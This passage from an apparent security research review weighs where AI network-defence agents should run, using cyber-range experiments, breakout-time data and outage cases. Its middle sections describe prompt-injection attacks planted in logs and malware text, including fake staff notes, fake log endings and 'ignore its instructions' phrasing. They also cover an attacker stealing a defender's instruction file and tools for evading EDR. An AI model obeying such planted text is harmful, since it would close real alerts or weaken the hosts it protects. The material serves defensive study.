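The paper reports one result for each combination and does not give the number of runs. It notes that outcomes vary between runs and need statistical evaluation. When Opus 4.6 defended one employee's machine, the attacker took 21 flags, one more than with no defence, so differences of a flag or two could be chance.

The main contrast is much harder to put down to luck. If each combination was a single session, there were eight sessions with every host covered and eight with one host covered. The attacker took no flags in all eight of the first group and at least four flags in every session of the second. If coverage made no difference, the probability of the eight zeros all landing in the full-coverage sessions would be

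1 ÷ C(16, 8) = 1 ÷ 12,870

where C(16, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight sessions out of sixteen.

The paper's percentages make the single agents look better than they were. They count every flag the attacker did not take as a success for the defender, including the ten on the large network that the attacker missed when nobody was defending. An agent that achieved nothing would score 33%. A fairer measure is

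share prevented = (flags taken without defence − flags taken with defence) ÷ flags taken without defence

Measured against the 20 flags that were at risk rather than all 30, the agent on one web server scores (20 − 18) ÷ 20, or 10%, where the paper reports 40%. The agent on the database server scores zero instead of 33%. The full-coverage defences still score 100%.

A more serious problem is that nobody measured whether legitimate users could still use the services. On the large network, the winning defenders set each host's firewall to drop incoming traffic by default, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that this made every server unreachable. The defenders had clear instructions to keep services running, but disconnecting all thirty machines would have produced the same flag count. The defenders on the small network also used default-drop rules, and the paper does not report whether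 users could still reach the services there.

The defenders also won mostly by securing hosts before the attacker got far. On the small network, the central agent finished securing all six hosts in 3 to 4 minutes with alias2-mini and 4 to 11 minutes with Opus 4.6, while the undefended attack took close to half an hour. This shows that an agent with wide access can lock down a network against a fairly slow intruder, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent could find and remove an established one. The task may not have needed a strong model, since alias2-mini matched Opus 4.6 as a defender despite failing to take a single flag as an attacker on any of eight MHBench networks. A fixed script that blocked incoming traffic on every host might have done as well, but the experiment did not test one.

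### A study that charged defenders for disruption

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these missing controls: a defender that did nothing, simulated staff at work, five human defenders and a penalty for taking machines out of service. The researchers ran 134 two-hour sessions, about 30 for each type of automated defender. But they tested only one placement, a central agent that receives records from sensors on the hosts.

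The network had 37 virtual machines in four zones. The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that combines machine-learning models with hand-written rules. In "guided" mode it went almost directly to a payroll server, and in "exploratory" mode it attacked more widely. Every 30 seconds, the defender checked for new alerts and could take one action. It could turn off a host, or isolate it by having the central firewall block traffic between that host and other zones.

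Each host had scores from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender paid a cost:

cost = (confidentiality + integrity) for each captured host + availability for each host turned off

Isolating a host carried a penalty of half its availability score. The payroll server, for example, scored 2, 5 and 5, so the penalty was 7 per step if it was captured and 2.5 if it was isolated. Even if isolation gave perfect protection, isolating the server in advance would be worthwhile only if the attacker had more than about a 36% chance of capturing it (2.5 ÷ 7).

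One automated defender followed a simple rule of responding to every alert it could act on. Two had learned in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, and one of these had trained with occasional false and missing alerts. None of the defenders was a language model. The table gives average costs with simulated staff present, so lower is better. The figures in brackets are the cost of the attack plus the cost of the defence.

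| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 10,875 (10,875 + 0) | 2,883 (2,883 + 0) |
| Responded to every alert | 12,157 (2,050 + 10,107) | 9,525 (1,479 + 8,046) |
| Learned with perfect alerts | 14,270 (1,815 + 12,456) | 13,205 (1,435 + 11,770) |
| Learned with unreliable alerts | 8,597 (3,032 + 5,565) | 5,812 (1,655 + 4,157) |
| Human operators | 2,875 (1,806 + 1,069) | 2,956 (2,141 + 815) |

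Every defender reduced the damage from the attack, and the automated ones cut it by 72 to 83% against the exploratory attacker. But when disruption from the defence is also counted, only one of the three defenders did better than no defence, and only against the exploratory attacker. Against the guided attacker, all three did much worse than no defence. All three would have looked successful if Nyberg and colleagues had counted only captured hosts, as the MHBench experiment did.

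False alerts were the main reason. With staff active, each type of alert had an average 3.3% chance of firing falsely at each step, or about eight false alerts of each type over a 240-step session. The human operators could take the same two actions but ignored far more of these alerts. There were only five operators, so their exact scores matter less than the size of the gap.

A good language model might also be better at recognising a false alert, but this study cannot show that. Some evidence suggests that language models can compete with trained agents of this kind. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes one that, without retraining, matched the best reinforcement-learning agent submitted to the CAGE-2 simulator. The survey also lists AutoBnB, which compares centralised and decentralised teams of agents in a tabletop exercise, so it tests how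 agents divide up decisions and not where they run.

Nyberg and colleagues also describe several mishaps that show what a central defender depends on. Their first isolation command cut a host off from every other zone, including the one that collected its records, so the defender could no longer monitor that host. They fixed this by exempting the monitoring traffic. An agent on the host could still have monitored it, but would also have needed an exemption to report what it found. Some commands never ran because the sensor software's queues were full, and the defender proceeded as if they had worked. The machine where the attacker started mistakenly had no sensor for the whole study, so the defender could neither observe nor remove the attacker there.

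### How fast intruders move

A defender has to act before the intruder reaches something valuable. The usual measure of the time available is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) found that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The average had been 48 minutes the year before, according to Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA* (2026). CrowdStrike's average covers only intrusions in which it observed the intruder moving between machines, so it leaves out those that defenders stopped earlier. CrowdStrike did not attribute the 27-second case to AI.

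Other security companies have found similar speeds in their own customers' incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports ReliaQuest's figures, and KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* covers more than 750 investigations. All these security companies sell faster defences, but their averages are fairly close.

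Some fast thefts have no breakout time. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that phones employees, takes over their accounts and copies data from online services without moving between machines.

| Source | What it measures | Typical time | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | First access to another machine | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on ReliaQuest, 2025 | First access to another machine | 34 minutes (average) | 4 minutes |
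| KBI.Media, on Unit 42, 2025 | First access to data theft | Not given | 72 minutes or less for the fastest quarter, down from 285 |
| CrowdStrike, July 2025 to June 2026 | Account takeover to data theft | Not given | Under 5 minutes |

An AI agent has since carried out a complete attack on an Amazon decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the Russian news article *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, describes an intrusion into a company network that took just under ten hours with the help of agents and would normally have taken weeks.

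### Where the defender's time goes

A defender's response time has three parts:

response time = detection + decision + action

An inline filter can complete all three in milliseconds if it recognises the traffic. It is the only placement that can reliably stop an attack before the first malicious request reaches the protected system, but it saves no time on attacks that it doesn't recognise or that don't pass through it.

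An embedded agent can detect attacks on its own host sooner by reacting to the first suspicious event. Central systems often collect a batch of records before analysing them. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) has a model read five minutes of records at a time. In its test attack, the main exploitation took 60 seconds, so the intruder could have finished minutes before the model began to read. Nyberg and colleagues' checks, which run every 30 seconds, add an average delay of only 15 seconds, which could still be too slow for a 27-second breakout. A central monitor that reads each record as it arrives would avoid most of this delay without moving the model onto the host.

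Choosing a response takes about as long wherever the model runs, unless the host has slower hardware. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) reports times for a system in which an algorithm chooses the response and a small, locally run language model writes the explanation. The algorithm took less than a tenth of a second. The explanation took 3.78 seconds, or 60% of the total response time, which implies a total of about 6.3 seconds. The system would respond sooner if it acted before writing the explanation, but then nobody could read the reasons before the action.

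Human decisions take far longer. In September 2026, intruders used two previously unknown flaws to enter the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, and AI agents then continued the attack. According to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, the institute detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to prepare its first response and needed another nine hours to contain the attack. Detection accounted for about 1% of the total, so a faster sensor or a model on every host would have saved almost no time.

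The vendor ReliaQuest claims that its AI agents contain attacks in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours for manual response, but that average doesn't show how many attacks the agents missed. Canale compared human review of every alert with a partly automated system in a simulation with 73 attack cases. The automated system immediately isolated the affected machine or account if the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts that the model called harmless, and sent the rest to a person. Automation cut the median time to containment from 28.7 minutes to 8.9, but the number of attacks contained fell from 32 to 17, partly because the model had closed alerts from real attacks. The simulation used an assumed distribution for human review delays, so the exact times are less informative than the drop in attacks contained.

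Being able to reach many machines saves a defender the most time when it acts to stop an attack. An embedded agent can stop a program on its own host at once, but stopping an intruder who has spread to ten machines requires ten agents or one defender that can act on all ten. The central agents on MHBench's small network changed six hosts in parallel. Nyberg and colleagues' defender could send only one command every 30 seconds, so it would have needed about eight minutes to isolate all sixteen staff computers. A central monitor without permission to act on its own may also have to wait for an analyst.

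Even a defender with wide reach can run out of time while detecting an attack. In one of two more realistic exercises by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a central agent took 32 minutes to detect the attacker and another 16 to contain it. It still won because it had tightened the firewalls before the attack began. On MHBench, too, the work done in the first few minutes decided the outcome.

Blocking one attempt may not end an attack. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. A defender that blocks one route and then waits an hour for approval to do more would be too slow against such an attacker. Columbus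 reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure, and that one proposed replacement is to time each stage of the response separately.

Many intruders work slowly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher) reports that in the 2025 cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Cutting the response time after detection from an hour to six minutes would shorten a 14-day intrusion by less than 0.3%. Against these intruders, keeping better records and connecting events across hosts would help defenders much more than a faster model.

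## When the intruder attacks the defender

An intruder who stays in a network for two weeks has time to find its defences and attack them. What the intruder gains depends on where the defender runs and what it can reach. In the invented intrusion, disabling an embedded agent on the web server would let the intruder work there unobserved, but the database server would still have its own agent. Capturing a central agent with administrator access would give the intruder control of both servers.

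### Two exercises on realistic networks

Two further exercises by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come closest to testing a central agent under attack. In these, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two training networks from the company CYBER RANGES. The defending agent worked from a separate machine, with a map of the network, administrator passwords for the hosts and a 30-minute head start. It could also use each network's existing monitoring tools, including a log store and Velociraptor, a program for searching hosts and running commands on them from one console. The defending model was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, the smaller model from the MHBench tests.

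| Network | Defender | Hosts captured | Length of run | Time to detect the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None (best run) | 11 | 4 h 11 min | No defender |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 hours |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min | About 20 minutes |
| Military | None | 16 | About 48 h over several sessions | No defender |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes |
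| Military | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min | Never |

The enterprise network imitates a technology company with about 20 hosts. The undefended attacker moved between machines there using default and reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, without exploiting any software flaws.

The attacker found this harder when Opus 4.6 was defending. The defender changed every password in the domain, the shared system of accounts for the company's Windows machines, and blocked an address that had made 6,192 login attempts. But it left the factory passwords on the log store and on Velociraptor. The attacker logged in to the log store and found the defender's password-changing commands, which the monitoring software had recorded along with the new passwords. The attacker used a domain administrator's password from these records to copy the scrambled passwords of every account in the domain, then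 used Velociraptor to run commands with full rights on six hosts.

The defender's effect was smaller than it looks in the table. The attacker took over the domain about four and a half hours into the 12-hour run. Against alias2-mini, which changed no passwords, it did so in an hour and 44 minutes, so the password changes may have delayed the attacker by less than three hours. It is also unclear whether the defender caused the drop from 11 hosts to 6, because an earlier undefended run ended with six hosts after some workstations crashed.

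The military network has about 15 hosts belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency. Before the attack began, Opus 4.6 removed malware that the exercise's designers had planted and added 17 rules to the two outer firewalls. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and took another 16 minutes to block its address on both firewalls and on three mail servers. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for another way in. It got partly around the block through a remote-access console that the defender had not secured, but never found a valid password. Several default passwords remained unchanged in deeper parts of the network that the attacker never reached.

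Without a defender, the attacker took about 48 hours to capture sixteen hosts. In separate undefended sessions of 4 to 11 hours, it held three to eight. Opus 4.6's session lasted seven hours, so sixteen is the wrong baseline for that result, and the model probably saved a handful of hosts.

The smaller model did little to earn its perfect score on the military network. It put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, both already in place, kept the attacker out. On the enterprise network, the smaller model detected the attacker much sooner than Opus 4.6 did and removed a backdoor that Opus 4.6 had left alone. But it did not change the default passwords and eventually locked itself out, and the attacker captured as many hosts as it had with no defender.

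Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned the networks and guessed passwords so heavily that it set off thousands of alerts. They think their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a careful intruder.

The enterprise exercise also weakens the case for central monitoring, because it shows that isolating the model achieves little if the tools around it are easy to break into. The defending agent ran on a separate machine, and the attacker never captured it. The attacker didn't need to, because the log store held a record of the defender's actions and Velociraptor offered the same control over the hosts that the defender had.

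### The stolen instructions

During development, the researchers ran the attacker and the defender on one shared management machine. The attacker read the defender's instruction file, which included administrator passwords for the monitoring tools and every managed host. The attacker used these passwords to get past all the defender's hardening. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines with separate file systems.

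The shared machine was not one of the protected hosts, so a diagram would have shown the defender as external. This did not protect the defender, because the attacker could read its files. Barriers around a defender's files, memory and credentials separate it from an intruder, and a different location helps only if it provides those barriers.

The contents of the file mattered as much as its location. If the instructions had contained a password for only one host, they would have exposed only that host. A designer could also keep passwords out of the instructions by having a separate service log in for the agent. An intruder who read the instructions would then learn the defender's plans but gain no access, though one who took control of the running agent could still use the service to log in.

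The published exercises do not show whether a central agent can survive a direct attack. When defences blocked the attacking agent, it turned to the software running the exercise and to the defender's own machine. The researchers therefore told it that both were out of bounds, a restriction a real intruder would not have.

### Instructions planted in the evidence

An intruder can also influence a defender without entering its machine. A web server logs the address each visitor requests and the name of the visitor's browser, and the visitor can set both to any text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider that keeps faithful logs will pass this text to every program that reads them. If one of those programs is a language model, the text can serve as a prompt injection.

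Text planted by an attacker can reach the model in every placement. An embedded agent on the web server reads the log directly, a central monitor reads a copy, and an inline model that judges web requests reads the text before any other system does. Classifiers that use only numerical flow records are not exposed to planted text, although Atif and Ali found other weaknesses in them.

Attackers now rarely succeed by planting crude commands in the records an AI agent reads, but plausible explanations often work. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. These are not security agents, but they read similar records and can run commands. The simulated attacker had no access to the system and could only send requests that caused errors, which the system recorded. Text the attacker planted in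 these records blamed the errors on a believable fault and suggested a harmful repair, such as going back to a software version with known flaws. Across 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents adopted the attacker's repair 90% of the time. When the researchers used ordinary injection commands instead, none succeeded, and the agents recognised just over half of them as malicious.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found the same pattern in artificial security logs. Planted text telling the model, GPT-4o mini, to ignore its instructions never caused it to label an attack harmless. But when the text imitated a note from security staff, the model labelled 68% of attacks harmless. Summaries were even easier to corrupt, and one kind of planted text, a fake end to the log followed by a verdict, succeeded in 96% of them. In these summaries, the model usually left out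 the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so an operator who checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of the failures.

Files can contain misleading text too. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 35 malicious programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified correctly and added text describing each as part of a genuine security product. The programs behaved as before, but Gemini now called 30 of them benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none benign, but the added text still affected them. GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the programs as less than malicious, although it had rated nine of those as only suspicious before the change.

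How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and asked eight models to investigate. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Sonnet ran other risky commands in 19% of these trials and in none of the trials with harmless logs, so the planted text still affected its behaviour. The strongest models of late 2026 may resist these attacks better, but most of these tests used fixed texts, and a determined intruder could keep rewriting the text until something worked.

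### Defences against planted text

Filters that look for hostile instructions have done badly on logs. Shah tried 32 attacks on two cloud providers' filters. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, though both detected the same text when it appeared outside a log. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) describes earlier tests of a filter that protects agents that analyse programs. The filter caught all 20 attacks planted in a program's text strings but only 15 of 24 planted in its functions, and attacks adapted to the filter evaded it in 13 of 20 cases.

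A second language model can catch more hostile log entries, but it adds delay. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard placed between the log store and the analysing model. The guard makes two extra model calls, one to screen the log entry and one to screen the answer. Detection of hostile entries rose from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless entries, but the median delay rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14. That would be far too slow for an inline filter, but it would hardly matter for a central monitor that already waits five minutes for late records. When a small model decided which entries needed the full check, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds and detection fell to 58%.

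The 94.5% figure may not hold for the attacks that worked best elsewhere. Koutidis and colleagues built their test by wrapping harmful requests from public collections in log entries. A false but believable repair looks much more like an ordinary log entry than those requests do.

Warning the model helps only partly. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini to treat a program's claims about itself as unverified, the number of malicious programs it called benign fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. They recommend that ordinary software check such claims first, for example by verifying the program's digital signature, and give the model the proven facts separately from the file's own description. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, marking log fields as untrusted reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Restricting the model to a few fixed answers reduced it to 11.8%.

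Pasquini and colleagues took a more radical approach. Before an agent reads a record, their defence replaces the parts that an outsider can write. This blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at diagnosing faults, because those parts are rarely needed to explain a fault. But a security investigator may need them as evidence. In the invented intrusion, for example, an outsider wrote the malicious request, and removing it would hide important evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* suggests a compromise in which software links events using only the fields that the provider wrote, while the model receives a shortened and clearly marked version of the visitor's text.

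The remaining option is to limit what a deceived model can do. When Shah told the models to report their findings without making repairs, seven of the eight ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama ran it in 30%. An agent with no means of making changes could not have run it.

Koutidis and colleagues let the model act, but only from a short list that includes blocking an address, stopping a program and disabling an account. The model picks an action and a target, and ordinary software checks the target's format and writes the command. In a live test, the model proposed 41 actions, of which 36 were correct. One named the wrong target in a form that the check would have rejected, and four blocked an address when the right response was to disable an account. Because the check covers only format, it would accept a customer's address as readily as an intruder's. Planted text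 could therefore still cause the defender to cut off its own users, though not to run a command of the attacker's choosing.

A successful prompt injection gives the attacker some use of the model's access rights, so the damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A deceived filter lets a malicious request through, while a deceived central monitor closes a real alert. A deceived central agent with administrator access could weaken every host, even if nobody broke into the machine it runs on.

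### Disabling security software on the host

Ransomware groups now routinely attack the security software on hosts they have taken over. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* (2026) reports that intruders consistently gain high privileges, then disable the EDR software, then encrypt the victim's files. In *EDR killers explained*, the security company ESET says it tracks almost 90 tools in active use for disabling EDR software.

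Most of these tools exploit drivers, the small programs that let an operating system control hardware. Many drivers run inside the kernel, and operating systems accept those that carry a trusted company's digital signature. An intruder can install a genuine driver with a known flaw and use the flaw to gain control of the kernel. *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026), a briefing from MS-ISAC, a US centre that shares threat information among state and local governments, reports that 54 of the tools ESET studied work this way, abusing 35 different drivers. The tool used by the Qilin ransomware group lists more than 300 EDR drivers to disable.

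These figures count tools and do not measure how often they succeed. The intruder also needs high privileges before using such a tool, which gives the defender a chance to act first. In the invented intrusion, an embedded agent could stop the program on the web server before it gained those privileges. Once the intruder controls the kernel, it can shut down a language-model agent on the same host like any other program.

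ESET also found tools that leave the EDR software running but stop it from communicating. An embedded agent with its model on the same host could still stop the intruder's program, but a central monitor could only have a firewall cut the host off from the network.

Security tools that act on many hosts also create a danger because an intruder who controls their console can use them on those hosts, and so has no reason to disable them. In the enterprise exercise, the attacker used Velociraptor's intended investigative functions on six machines.

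### Can AI expose how a defence works?

EDR software has to make some decisions on the host, so some of its rules must be stored there. Vendors encrypt or disguise these rules, and intruders once needed rare skills and much time to work them out. In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, Elze (2026) argues that this protection is disappearing. The security firm TrustedSec used language models to study five commercial products, and work that had taken skilled engineers weeks took days, though people still had to check the results. In *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps reports that the five endpoint products it encounters most often are open to this kind of analysis.

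Elze gives no measurements for each product, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Both firms are paid to test clients' defences and have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. But they reached similar conclusions, and the underlying argument is sound. A product's settings can list folders or programs that it ignores, and an intruder who can read that list knows where to hide.

Such products may still be useful, and Elze does not claim otherwise. The OWASP Core Rule Set has always been public, and it still catches many attacks. A defence that works only because nobody understands it is much more vulnerable than one that removes the intruder's options. Vendors can use language models to find the same gaps, with the advantage of having the source code. Elze replies that an attacker can exploit a gap within days of finding it, while a vendor may need weeks or months to test a fix and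 deliver it to every customer.

An intruder who copied an embedded language model and its instructions from one host could practise against them in private until an attack went unnoticed. With a central model, the intruder would have to practise on the live defence, where each failure might raise an alert. A central model loses some of this advantage if it is freely downloadable, because the intruder can practise on another copy, though without the organisation's instructions and past records.

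Elze advises organisations to write their own detection rules in the central log store, using the raw records from the EDR software, and to monitor logins to the account system. An intruder who has studied the product on the host will not find those rules there. This is a good reason to keep part of the decision-making off the host, even when the sensors have to stay on it.

### Flaws in firewalls

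A firewall at the edge of a network is exposed to the whole internet. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that edge devices and remote-access gateways made up 22% of the targets when intruders exploited software flaws, up from 3% the year before. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in these devices during the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

In an emergency directive in September 2025, CISA ordered US federal agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of intrusion. Attackers had used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on the devices. They had also altered the memory the devices use to start up, so their access could survive a restart or software upgrade.

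The CYBER RANGES attacker needed no such flaws. In the undefended enterprise run, it entered the edge firewall through a default account on the firewall's administration page. When alias2-mini was defending, it got in by guessing the password within 15 minutes.

An intruder who controls a firewall can change its rules and let any traffic through. A language model that advises the firewall from another machine would not prevent this, because the intruder could configure the firewall to disregard the model's verdicts. But the firewall does not normally hold logins for the hosts behind it, so the intruder would still have to break into those hosts.

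### Ease of capture and what it gives away

The placements differ both in how an intruder reaches the defender and in what capturing it is worth.

| Placement | How an intruder reaches it | What its capture gives away |
|---|---|---|
| External filter | From the internet, through a flaw or a weak password | Control of the traffic that crosses it, and the contents if it decrypts them |
| Embedded agent | From its own host, usually after gaining administrator rights | Freedom to act unobserved on that host, and any logins the agent holds for others |
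| Monitor beneath the operating system | Through a flaw in the hypervisor, or through the machine that manages it | Potentially every virtual machine on that computer |
| Central monitor | Through the accounts and software of the log store or the model's machine | Security records from every host, and the power to close alerts |
| Central agent with administrator access | Through the same accounts and software, or a file that holds its passwords | Administrator control of every host |

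An embedded agent is the easiest to reach and often the least valuable to capture, since the intruder already controls its host. A central agent with administrator access is harder to reach but more valuable to capture. Suppose it protects thirty hosts and an intruder has a 5% chance of capturing it. The intruder gains 1.5 hosts on average, but the actual outcome is either none or all thirty.

Credentials can remove the embedded agent's advantage. Suppose each of the thirty hosts has its own agent, each agent holds a login that works on all thirty, and the intruder has an independent 5% chance of capturing each one. The probability of capturing at least one is

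1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

and one is enough to control the whole network. Thirty agents that each hold a login only for their own host avoid this danger. They also lose the ability to stop an intruder on any other machine.

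## Damage done by the defence itself

A central agent that can repair every host on a network can also break every host by mistake. It may make a wrong decision, such as blocking a backup that looks like data theft, or it may crash. In both cases, where the agent sits affects how many people lose service and how hard the damage is to undo.

In the invented company, a bad rule on the edge firewall could block every customer, but the servers and their data would be unharmed and an engineer could delete the rule in a minute. An embedded agent on the database server could delete a file that the database needs, which is harder to repair but affects only that server. A central monitor that only advises analysts can waste their time or close a real alert. A central agent with administrator access could delete the same file on every machine that has it.

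A company usually runs the same security software on all its machines, so a single faulty update from the vendor can break them together. This weakens the apparent advantage of embedded agents, that each can damage only one machine.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, caused customers' Windows computers to crash, restart and crash again. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike had not tested the update properly. Falcon runs partly as a driver inside the Windows kernel. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that the update changed the data Falcon uses to detect malware, which triggered a fault in the driver. Windows can close an ordinary program that makes a serious memory error and carry on, but such an error in a kernel driver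 stops the whole computer.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). The disruption was disproportionately large because many providers of critical services used CrowdStrike.

Recovery was slow because the crash also blocked the usual way of delivering repairs. A computer that keeps crashing as it starts may never stay on long enough to download a corrected update, and remote administration tools can't reach it either. Staff therefore had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and other experts to help customers. It later developed "quick machine recovery", which delivers repairs through a separate recovery system to computers that cannot start normally. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft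 Gives Security Partners First Dibs at New Windows Security Platform* notes that this should, in theory, spare staff this manual work.

Microsoft also tightened its rules for the security vendors in its partner programme. SecurityWeek reports that they must release updates gradually, to one group of machines after another, and monitor the results. If CrowdStrike had stopped its update after it reached 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. With gradual release, however, the last group waits longest for protection against new malware.

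The outage came from a fault in the driver that Falcon used to monitor and control the machine. It did not involve a language model, and moving a model off the host would not have prevented it. A central monitor that gets its data from a kernel driver exposes its hosts to the same danger.

### Microsoft's alternative to the kernel

Microsoft's longer-term response was to let security products work without a kernel driver of their own. It called the main vendors together in September 2024 and gave some of them a private preview of the Windows Endpoint Security Platform in July 2025. On November 17, 2026, it announced that the platform was generally available on Windows 11.

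With this platform, the security product runs in "user mode", like an ordinary program, and Windows does the work that requires the kernel. For example, when a program tries to change a file, Windows can notify the product, which applies its own detection rules and may request that Windows block the change. If the product crashes, the computer should keep running. Windows can also recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup. However, IlSoftware.it points out that a security program outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply a bad rule.

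Adoption has only just begun. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to support the platform in at least one product by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft expects to offer a preview of Defender. ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI have given dates in the first half of 2027. According to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, the platform was an optional alternative to kernel mode when Microsoft announced the platform's preview in 2025. There is still no general ban on kernel drivers.

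The main objection to Microsoft's platform is that security products may be able to see less. Its first version covers files, running programs, the Registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which controls programs' access to system resources. Vendors that rely on the platform have to wait for Microsoft to add anything else they want to record, which they could do themselves with their own drivers. CrowdStrike is keeping Falcon's existing kernel protections and adding the platform to them, which suggests that it does not yet consider the platform a full substitute.

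Tampering is another concern, because an intruder with administrator rights can usually stop an ordinary program more easily than a kernel driver. A product in user mode therefore depends on Windows to protect it. But running in the kernel has not kept products safe either, since most of the tools ESET studied exploit a flawed driver to disable EDR software. The new design should make crashes less damaging, but testers won't know how much it reduces detection until they can compare finished products with the kernel versions.

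### Failing open and failing closed

The Windows machines that crashed in 2024 had, in effect, failed closed, although nobody had chosen that. When designers can choose, their choice also affects what an intruder can gain by crashing the defence. If the defence fails open, the intruder gets a way in, and if it fails closed, the victim's service shuts down.

For an external filter, the choice affects every host behind it, but the operator can choose separately for different kinds of traffic. The invented company might let customers' requests through if the filter breaks, because blocking them would stop all its sales. It could still block transfers from the database server to the internet, which it rarely needs. If a single failure could disable both policies, separate devices would have to enforce them.

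The same choice arises when an intruder floods a filter's language model with suspicious-looking requests, because the filter needs a rule for requests the model does not classify in time.

A resident program that only records events fails open, meaning that the host keeps working unmonitored if the program crashes. If the program has to approve each new process, the operating system needs a time limit, after which it either starts the process unchecked or refuses to start it. Refusing every process could prevent staff from opening the tools they need to fix the problem. A fault in a kernel driver stops the whole machine, whichever option was chosen.

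A monitor beneath the operating system can fail closed with less damage. As Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed, the hypervisor can pause only the virtual machine that has lost its detector. That machine's memory survives, so it can resume where it stopped once the detector is running again. Customers would still notice the pause if that machine were the web server. A hypervisor crash would be much worse, because it would stop every virtual machine on that computer.

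A central monitor that reads copies of events always fails open unless another device enforces a block. Its failure may also go unnoticed, because a lack of alerts can mean either that the monitor is broken or that there is nothing to report. If a central agent that makes changes fails halfway through a job, its unfinished changes stay in place.

### The defender that locked itself out

A defending agent made this kind of mistake in one of the CYBER RANGES exercises that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran. The smaller model, alias2-mini, was defending the enterprise network and had split the work among 66 parallel agents. At hour 4, a hardening agent disabled password logins on the defender's own machine.

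A defending agent disabled password login on a machine without first installing a login key. Disabling password login is normally good practice, because keys are much harder to guess than passwords. But the agent itself reached that machine over the network with a password, so the change locked it out permanently and ended its defence of the whole network.

The attacker had taken over the domain more than two hours before the lockout, so the lockout did not decide the exercise, but it did remove any chance of a late recovery. In both this exercise and the MHBench experiment, each step was reasonable but the order was wrong. The single-host agent in MHBench blocked its own access by closing a firewall before adding an exception for itself.

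Remote defenders are especially prone to cutting off their own access because it depends on settings they can change. An agent on the affected machine could still reverse a bad login or firewall setting if its model also ran there. If the model ran in a provider's data centre, a firewall rule that blocked all traffic would cut the agent off from the model it needed to find the error.

### Why most alerts are false

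Mistakes are also common because attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

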